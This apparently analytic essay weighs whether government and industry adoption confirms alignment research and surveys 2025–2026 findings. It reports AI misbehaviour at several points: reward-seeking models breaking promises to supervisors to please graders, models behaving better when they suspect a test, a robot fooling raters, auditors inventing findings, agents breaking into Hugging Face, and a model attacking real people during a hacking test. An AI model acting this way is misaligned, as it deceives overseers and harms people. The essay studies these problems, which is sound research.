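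The most useful thing for other funders to copy from Hewlett might be the small grant it made in 2003, but they would need to make it about fifteen years earlier in a programme's life than Hewlett did. A few reviewers could spend a year finding out which of a field's claims have held up and which questions remain unanswered, while the funder still has time to act on the findings. In alignment, the hard part would be finding reviewers who know the subject well and have never depended on the funder paying for the review.

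## Whether adoption by governments and companies is independent confirmation

Governments and AI companies seem able to provide the outside review that funders of alignment research need, because they have their own money and are harmed by their own mistakes. A company whose chatbot ignores instructions will lose customers, and a ministry that underestimates an AI system may be unprepared for a cyberattack. When they use alignment research, they test it independently of its donors.

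Adoption can be very weak evidence of a field's intellectual maturity, depending on who adopted what and why. American agencies paid for remote viewing for more than twenty years, and American officials took up cybernetics largely because the Soviet Union had.

*Independent validation* is a favourable judgement by people who do not share the field's patrons, staff or assumptions. Adoption comes close to this if it meets three conditions:

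- Separate money: the field's patrons didn't pay for the decision or for the people who made it.
- Separate people: those who judged the work didn't come from the field and don't expect to work in it later.
- Separate grounds: they relied on something they had checked themselves, rather than on the field's own arguments or another adopter's example.

Governments and companies can adopt a field's concerns, procedures or scientific findings, and adopting findings is the strongest evidence of the three that the field is mature. A government that worries about AI systems deceiving people has adopted a concern. If it makes companies test for deception, it has adopted a procedure. It adopts a finding when it relies on a particular result, such as evidence that a certain test catches deceptive models.

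By these standards, most adoption of alignment work so far is only partly independent, and little of it involves findings.

| Adopter | Money | People | Grounds | What it adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (human-feedback training) | Separate | Mostly separate | Separate | A finding |
| OpenAI (safety cases) | Mostly separate | Not separate | Partly separate | A procedure |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mostly separate | Partly separate | Partly separate | A concern and procedures |
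| US testing centre | Separate | Mostly separate | Hard to tell | A concern and procedures |
| California, New York and Illinois | Separate | Unclear | Unclear | A concern and procedures |

### Training models on people's choices

RLHF is the best example of adoption as evidence. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described an early version in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). They wanted to train AI systems on tasks that are easy to recognize but hard to define, such as a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices, the robot could do a backflip.

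The method works by turning choices into scores. A separate *reward model* learns to give each clip, or each answer from a chatbot, a score r that fits this formula:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Developers then train the main model to produce whatever scores highly.

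In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied this method to language models. People preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Later that year, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with a similar method.

OpenAI's own adoption doesn't meet the conditions very well. Christiano and Leike helped write the 2022 paper too, and Open Philanthropy had given the company $30 million in 2017. Meta is a better case. It used RLHF for its Llama 2 chatbots in 2023, while its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was publicly dismissing fears that AI would take over. Meta presumably used the method because it made the chatbots better. (Dustin Moskovitz co-founded the company, but he had left in 2008.)

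Meta's experience confirms that training on people's choices makes a chatbot more useful. Alignment researchers also want to know whether such training will keep a much more capable system safe when it does things that people can't judge. The 2017 experiments had already produced a small example of this problem. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The reward model couldn't correct this because it had learned from people who were fooled.

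Commercial success is weak evidence that RLHF will keep stronger models safe. Suppose 95% of companies would adopt RLHF whether or not it was going to work on those models, because it improves today's products either way. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and widespread adoption would be no evidence that the method will keep stronger models safe.

A defender could say that this is too strict, because models have become far more capable since 2022 and each new generation has tested RLHF again. That is some evidence, but developers have also added many other training methods and safeguards, so it is hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to RLHF.

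### Safety frameworks and safety cases

The largest developers also publish safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards for models that have them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company's framework therefore required stronger safeguards.

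Such a threshold concerns what a model can do, which is easier to test than how it will behave when unmonitored. A company can follow its framework faithfully without having a reliable way to test for alignment.

OpenAI has also begun to use *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that by November the company had introduced them and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before release.

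OpenAI had its own reasons to adopt this procedure, since its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. But safety cases come from older industries, so adopting them is weak evidence about alignment research. An aircraft engineer can base a safety case on decades of data about how parts fail, while an AI company has to use results from alignment research. If those results are poor, the document may do little more than reassure people, like the unread econometric analysis Meyer and Rowan describe.

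Outside assessors could help. In November OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first "embedded" assessors, who work on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and settling disputes. These rules address part of the problem, but assessors like Apollo and METR come from AI safety themselves. Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in while running on a $36 million grant, and Stan names Coefficient Giving as its funder. Redwood doesn't depend on OpenAI for its income, but it does depend on alignment's main patron, so its work is a better check on the company than on the field.

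Assessors also need the company's staff to speak freely. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the three dispute this. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he said that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers feared that messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

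These accounts don't establish who is right. Either way, a company can dismiss the people best placed to point out that a safety case is weak, so its approval of its own safety case can't count as independent validation.

### The British institute and its co-funders

Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. The government pays for it, so its core funding is separate from the donors', but its staff are less separate from the field. It has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*.

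The institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models, so it depends on goodwill for access and has a reason to be tactful even if nobody asks it to be. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

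Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organizations in ten other countries, often set up with British help. Several national institutes also use Inspect, the British institute's testing software, which makes results easier to compare. But governments that follow Britain's example and use its tools haven't each judged the field independently, just as five markers of maturity funded by one patron aren't five independent pieces of evidence.

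The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund that has given more than £27 million to over 60 research projects. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The AI Security Institute also lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Canadian and Australian public bodies, and several philanthropic funds as backers. Coefficient Giving isn't listed, which makes the project more independent of the field's main patron than most alignment research, but it is less independent of the companies. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's grant doesn't influence which projects receive money. That may be true, and the institute had already vetted the proposals, but the companies are still helping to pay for research that may reflect badly on their products.

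The project's website describes this support as evidence of "a growing global consensus" that alignment is an urgent problem. The backers may share that concern, but they haven't agreed on a method that works. If they had, they presumably wouldn't need to fund so much basic research.

The project's advisers include Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, and Shafi Goldwasser, who made her career in cryptography, an older field with strict standards of proof. Goldwasser's support is better evidence than Shlegeris's that alignment contains real technical problems, though it doesn't show that anyone has solved them.

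Staff also move from government back to organizations that the donors fund. A UK government press release for the launch of the Alignment Project quoted Geoffrey Irving as the institute's chief scientist. Irving now leads Resolution, and Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* names the foundation as its only initial funder. The grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project and took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Nothing suggests that Irving's decisions in government were improper, but experts who know that a patron may fund their next job are not fully independent of it.

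The government's commitment to this kind of funding is also uncertain. In February 2026 the UK government expected to open a second round of grants (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). According to the institute's website, a similar programme is now unlikely in 2026, though the institute plans other academic grants.

### A government that distrusts the donors

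The United States is a harder test because the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). The administration has still kept the testing centre it inherited from the Biden administration. It renamed the centre the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and later gave it a longer name with "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI".

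In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, but Burns lasted four days. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes the removal to Burns's ties to Anthropic. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that a department official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

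If officials this suspicious of the field still want someone to test AI models, their concern probably doesn't come only from the field's donors. But that concern hasn't led to much testing. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. It has also stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems.

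Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the centre will soften its findings to please the industry, while others think the connection could bring it more money and attention. Without published reports, outsiders cannot tell which is happening. An agency that is independent of the donors who fund alignment research can still have political reasons to reach a particular answer.

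### What the state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois is the first state to add annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

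Most of these requirements would be sensible even if alignment research had produced nothing useful. A legislator who doubts every alignment method might be even more eager for companies to report incidents. The laws are therefore good evidence that politicians take AI risks seriously, but weak evidence that they accept any of the field's findings.

Governments and companies may not even agree on the concern. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with California's SB 1047. The Blueprint treated discrimination as a safety problem, while the bill was mainly about mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could pass one standard and fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for different groups to work together without defining it. This looseness helps to pass laws, but counting the votes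 for them would exaggerate how much people agree, as counting uses of "behavioral sciences" once did.

### Donor-funded staff in government

Some of the people advising governments have held donor-funded posts. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had helped to start Horizon with almost $3 million. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

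Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called this a conflict of interest, because the fellows might work on laws that affected their funder's interests. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing them. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme didn't pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. However, Open Philanthropy said in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It added that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

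The senators' offices mostly played down the fellows' influence. Martin Heinrich's office said that the senator made the decisions and that senior aides supervised the fellow. Todd Young's office said that its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology.

Later figures suggest that Horizon isn't partisan. It has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. But many got government jobs after their fellowships, so a donor's early support can have a lasting effect on who works in government.

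People also moved into government from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the Biden White House in 2021 and hired a colleague from the centre, Ben Buchanan, who became one of the main designers of limits on chip exports to China. Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that such arrangements let technology companies influence policy from inside the government. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university.

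Even if all these replies are true, the government's judgement wasn't fully independent. Officials can act honestly and still share the assumptions of the people who trained them. The policies in question, such as export controls and licences for AI developers, also had little to do with whether any alignment method works.

### Whether a small field can supply its own judges

The best defence of these arrangements is that the government had few other places to look for expertise. Zwetsloot said agencies would ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that company lobbyists couldn't overpower them. Bioethicists once filled government commissions for much the same reason. Someone who has never trained a model could easily miss a flaw in a safety test.

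This is a good reason to hire people from the field, but it doesn't make their approval independent. If donors paid to train most of the available experts, those experts will end up in government whether the field's ideas are right or wrong.

The defence is also weaker than it was in 2023. Most safety papers at the big machine-learning conferences now come from people with no visible tie to the field's organizations or funders, and some of them could review the evidence. Agencies could also have alignment specialists design the tests, and statisticians and security engineers decide what the results show.

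### What stronger confirmation would look like

One of the closest examples so far came from an accident. In July 2026 the British institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

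Here a government institute repeated a result using its own evidence and extended it to several companies' products. It advised other testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model seems to be treating the situation as a simulation. But the institute exists to look for dangers like this, so it was hardly a sceptic, and it confirmed a failure of alignment rather than a method for preventing one.

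Adoption by a sceptical agency would be more convincing. Suppose a defence ministry wants an AI agent to manage its supply orders, and its engineers doubt that the agent would ever sabotage them. An alignment group says its monitoring method catches 90% of sabotage attempts. The engineers agree to cancel the project if the method catches fewer than 160 of 200 attempts, then hide those attempts in the records. If it catches 180 and the ministry then requires the method for all such systems, people with no stake in alignment will have checked a finding and changed an expensive decision because of it.

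Approval by governments and companies would be stronger evidence if they also published the methods they rejected, because approval from a reviewer who approves everything isn't evidence. The Illinois audits could begin to provide this record in 2028, if the auditors are free to report which safety claims they couldn't confirm.

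## What alignment research has established so far

In 2025 and 2026, alignment researchers produced several findings that other people can test, mostly about how training changes a model's behaviour. They have made much less progress towards agreeing on what the field's problems are or which projects would help solve them.

### What belongs to the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, asked what makes a project count as AI safety research and found that "no consensus has emerged in practice". Many researchers would probably accept a definition of AI safety as work to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By that definition, research on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation belongs to the field. But researchers often treat these topics as marginal and reserve the name for work on catastrophic risks from future systems.

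The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to use the simple definition, so that each attempt to reduce harm is judged on its merits. That may be a good way to decide whom governments should consult, but it would make agreement on problems harder to find, because someone who tests hiring software for bias and someone who studies whether a model would resist shutdown hardly need each other's results. Bridgespan's advice to define a field narrowly would make agreement easier to find. So it is fairer to look for agreement within alignment than across everything called AI safety.

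Roytburg and Miller describe how people in AI ethics complain that speculative catastrophes distract from the people AI harms now, while engineers complain that calls for justice are too vague to build into a model. The wider argument would be hard to settle with an experiment because these disagreements are mostly about what is worth doing.

Alignment researchers disagree about what their field has established so far, as did the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* in 2024. A more recent study recorded researchers arguing over particular projects.

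### Which projects look worth doing

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked in *TASTE* whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research. Their only available source of right answers was the opinion of experienced researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a person's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

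| Preferences included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 pairs of proposals in the final test | 77% |

For the final test, they kept only pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. The 77% is therefore an estimate for cases selected to be clear. Requiring another researcher to have scored both proposals gives 83%, but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. For ordinary cases, agreement was close to chance, and discussion didn't help much unless people were already confident.

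Reviewers disagree about proposals in older sciences as well as in alignment. In *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Cole, Cole and Simon had new reviewers judge 150 proposals in solid-state physics, chemical dynamics and economics that the US National Science Foundation had already considered. The foundation had funded half of them, and the new reviews would have reversed about a quarter of its decisions.

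The 75% and 77% figures are close mostly by coincidence. The science foundation's figure combines several reviewers' opinions of each proposal and includes the difficult cases, while the final test in TASTE compares individuals and leaves out most difficult cases. A like-for-like comparison would probably give alignment a lower figure. Still, solid-state physics was a mature science in 1981, so disagreement about proposals is fairly weak evidence of immaturity. Physicists agree much more about finished results than about what to try next, so a better test would have been to ask the ten researchers which published alignment results they rely on.

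The reasons for disagreement may be more informative than the percentages. Baig and colleagues classified them from transcripts of the discussions:

- In 37% of cases the cause was fairly mundane. Someone had misread the proposal, didn't know about earlier work, or found the text or the question unclear.
- In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize or how future AIs would behave.
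- In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success.
- The remaining 19% had other causes.

The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, so more careful reading would remove much of the first group of disagreements. The disagreements about facts matter most for alignment's maturity, because many concern systems that don't exist yet.

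All ten researchers came from MATS or from Constellation, a safety research centre. Some of their agreement may reflect similar training, and researchers from elsewhere might agree with them less.

AI models did worse than the researchers. The best one, Claude Fable 5, matched the chosen answers 60% of the time, and the others were near chance. One explanation is that the researchers' shared standards are mostly unwritten, so reading the field's papers isn't enough to learn them. But models also tended to overrate proposals that stuck closely to the question, which the researchers had instructions not to do, so the poor scores don't rule out a standard that can be learned.

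### Reward-seeking, from argument to measurement

Alignment does better at building on earlier results, and research on *reward-seeking* is a good recent example. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model might learn to do what its developers wanted, or it might learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that instead, which is reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers wanted.

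For years people could mainly argue about whether training would produce reward-seeking models. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model posted on a forum, offered a reason to expect that it would. Skill at one type of puzzle helps only on that puzzle, but working out what the grader will reward can help on every task. In the toy model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still become dominant if the training tasks were varied enough.

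Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to measure it in real models. They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, written to look like news articles or textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards some feature f while the developer prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same task and calculated:

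grader gap = (how often f appears when the grader likes f and the developer doesn't) − (how often f appears when the developer likes f and the grader doesn't)

The gap will be negative if the model follows its developer and near zero if it ignores both. In the second case, the gap will stay near zero even if reading so much about f makes the model use f more often, because both copies read about it.

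Researchers tested saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. An early copy broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late copy, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

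The same thing happened with harmless questions of coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies of the model sided with the grader more than early ones, though the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers, or between either group and a fictional European law, the gaps changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the model had simply become more obedient to everyone.

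Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on two models that Redwood Research had separately trained to cheat on tests. One, based on OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b, had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The other model's gap changed far less, and Højmark and colleagues report that this matched Redwood's own view of how thoroughly each model had learned to cheat. This is accumulation in a fairly strict sense, because one group used another group's models to check its measurement.

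Outsiders can repeat only part of this work. Anyone with enough computing power can run gpt-oss-120b, but the finding that reward-seeking grew during training depends on copies of o3 that belong to OpenAI.

### Borrowing from population genetics

Measuring the gap shows that reward-seeking grew but doesn't explain why. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood published a mathematical framework for addressing this question. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents the framework as a shared basis for testing the qualitative arguments that dominate the subject.

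Two papers from the previous month help to explain this kind of approach, because they use equations from the study of evolution. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which in its simplest form is:

change in a trait's average = Cov(w, z) / average w

In biology, z is the trait and w is the number of offspring. Cov, the covariance, is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. For a language model, the individuals are possible answers, and w is how much training multiplies the probability of each one.

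Suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader, and training multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and of the rest by 0.8. The average multiplier, w, is 1, and its covariance with mentioning the grader is 0.1, so the share of answers that mention the grader rises from 50% to 60%. This can happen even if nobody rewards mentioning the grader, as long as answers that mention it tend to be good for some other reason.

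*Trait Hitchhiking* shows this in a small artificial system, where an unrewarded trait spread when it accompanied good answers and declined when it accompanied bad ones. A trait that no answer displayed couldn't spread. The paper then tests the equation on small language models.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a close relative, the replicator equation, to predict how reinforcement learning will change a model. The inputs are how common each behaviour is before training, how much reward it earns, and a constant for the training method, which the developers estimated from a single run. They compared their predictions with 318 runs and report that changes to the reward accurately predicted how far training would suppress misbehaviour.

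This comes closer than most alignment research to meeting Kuhn's standard for a science, which requires a prediction that can fail and a theory that explains why it should succeed. However, the developers tested it on their own model, and another training method would need a new constant. It also works only for behaviours that someone has thought to measure.

The framework by van der Weij and colleagues predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training should favour strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* had suggested much the same from a toy model. The prediction would interest people outside this small group of papers, and a laboratory could test it by training identical models on 10 kinds of task and on 1,000, then measuring the grader gap in each. If the gap didn't grow with variety, that would cast doubt on the framework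 or the measurement.

Some researchers doubt that reward-seeking is the right category. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a model could instead care about something close to reward, which would carry different risks. Schoen, who helped measure reward-seeking in o3, points out that o3 almost certainly wasn't trained alongside other agents, whereas newer models presumably were. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, agents sometimes behaved in ways that a simple reward-seeker wouldn't, and Schoen thinks explaining those cases is now the most important task. These disagreements are useful because each side can say what behaviour would count against its view.

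### Whether good behaviour carries over

Developers can train a model only on situations they have thought of, so they need to know whether good behaviour will carry over to other situations. Two judgements made within Anthropic in 2026 seem to conflict.

In May, Kutasov and colleagues reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that some training carries over very well to different situations. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test where they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

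In December, Jack Lindsey wrote in the *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Both can be right. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models directly on cases like those in the test, and the models improved on the test but not in separate audits, the kind of narrow change Lindsey describes. The optimistic reading is that the poor results come from training models on examples, and that developers can avoid them by teaching the reasons for good behaviour. But it's also possible that researchers have only found one method that worked on some older models and can't predict when it will work again.

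OpenAI has evidence that supports optimism about alignment. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic situations, including ones from health care and education. The models improved on over 80% of the more than 50 benchmarks tested. The improvements extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted when people tried to provoke bad behaviour.

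In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to repeat the study on open models, using training data they built themselves because OpenAI hadn't released its own. They reproduced the main results on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of the model Redwood used, but the effects were much weaker on two newer models from other developers. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data was too poor to teach those two models much, and that newer models had less room to improve.

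If either explanation is right, the original finding still holds. But both are guesses, and the finding might instead depend on something particular to OpenAI's models. Samyani and Jozdien published their code, data and trained models, so others can test this. The obvious first step would be better data for the newer models.

### When a model suspects a test

All of these studies score a model's behaviour on tests, and reward-seeking makes the scores hard to interpret. A model that seeks graders' approval will try to do well on an alignment test, so a good score is weak evidence of how it will behave in situations it treats as ungraded. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

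Suppose a well-aligned model passes a test 95% of the time, and a badly aligned one passes 20% of the time if it suspects nothing. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 4.75 and would raise the probability of good alignment from 50% to about 83%. But suppose the badly aligned model suspects a test nine times out of ten, and then behaves as well as the aligned one. It passes about 88% of the time, so the ratio falls to about 1.1 and a pass raises the probability only to 52%. Repeating the test a thousand times wouldn't fix this, because the model would suspect most of the repeats too.

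Reading a model's written reasoning only partly helps to detect reward-seeking. In tests for this behavior, the two copies of o3 discussed graders in 30% to 32% of cases but took actions aimed at a grader in 39% to 42%, so at least some of those actions came without any such discussion.

This is one reason Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs through training. When they instead stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models noticed the trick. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Training on documents makes the trick harder to notice, though a more capable model might still recognize that its beliefs about graders are oddly specific.

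The same method could test the optimistic findings. Researchers could measure the grader gap before and after training a model on beneficial traits. If the model became more honest even when it believed graders reward dishonesty, that would be strong evidence that training had changed more than its guesses about what earns reward. If its honesty disappeared in that case, many of the improved benchmark scores would mean much less.

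### Models that don't stay still

The phage group and its successors could compare results for decades because *Escherichia coli* stayed roughly the same, but alignment researchers study models that companies replace within months. *Teaching Claude Why* used Claude models that were already old, and the o3 study describes a model that OpenAI has long since surpassed.

Alignment researchers don't yet have the models that worry them most. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* compares deliberately misaligned models to the organisms biologists use in laboratories. Biologists can check whether a finding in mice also holds in people, but alignment researchers can't do the same for their findings because they don't know what the models they worry about will look like.

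Optimists can reply that turnover in models helps test findings, because a finding that holds for five generations of models from three companies probably doesn't depend on the details of any of them. But someone has to repeat the studies, and researchers usually get more credit for a new result on the newest model. Open models such as gpt-oss make studies easier to repeat, since they stay available after their developers move on.

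Findings about training may also last longer than findings about a model. The Price equation applies to any model, as it does to any species. If researchers can show that it predicts behaviour in large models as well as small ones, the next release won't make that result obsolete, though they would still have to measure each new model to use it.

### Some parts are further along than others

Automated auditing, in which one AI model questions another to find hidden bad behaviour, may be the area of alignment research closest to maturity. Researchers share a problem and can check their results, because they plant the behaviour themselves and see whether the auditor finds it. Research on it has also grown quickly. Anthropic researchers released an auditing tool, Petri, in 2025. Later work found that automated auditors often behaved unrealistically, and AuditBench, a benchmark, found that they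 largely failed against models trained to resist them.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained models to audit other models for misbehaviour. Their first attempts failed because the auditors learned to make up alarming findings. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and included some target models with no hidden misbehaviour. A small model trained this way matched a much larger one overall, with very few false alarms, and also did well on targets from AuditBench. It is less clear whether it would find misbehaviour that arose by accident, because nobody has a list of correct answers to check its findings against.

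Interpretability is larger and older, but its researchers still disagree about basic concepts. Many have assumed that networks use *superposition*, packing unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and have built elaborate tools to separate them. Nick Cammarata, who helped popularize the idea, now argues that networks mostly don't do this. According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), Cammarata examined the open model Qwen3-32B and found that about 90% of neurons seemed to have one main function, while only 2% to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures.

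Jan Betley suspects that the trouble with concepts goes beyond interpretability. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) argues that the language researchers use to describe models is probably holding back alignment science, and that better terms would more closely match how training works. Equations from population genetics might eventually supply some of those terms, since researchers who use them must specify exactly which trait they are counting.

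People can at least settle the argument about superposition by looking at the model. Researchers who disagree with Cammarata can download the same model, examine the same neurons and say which ones he got wrong.
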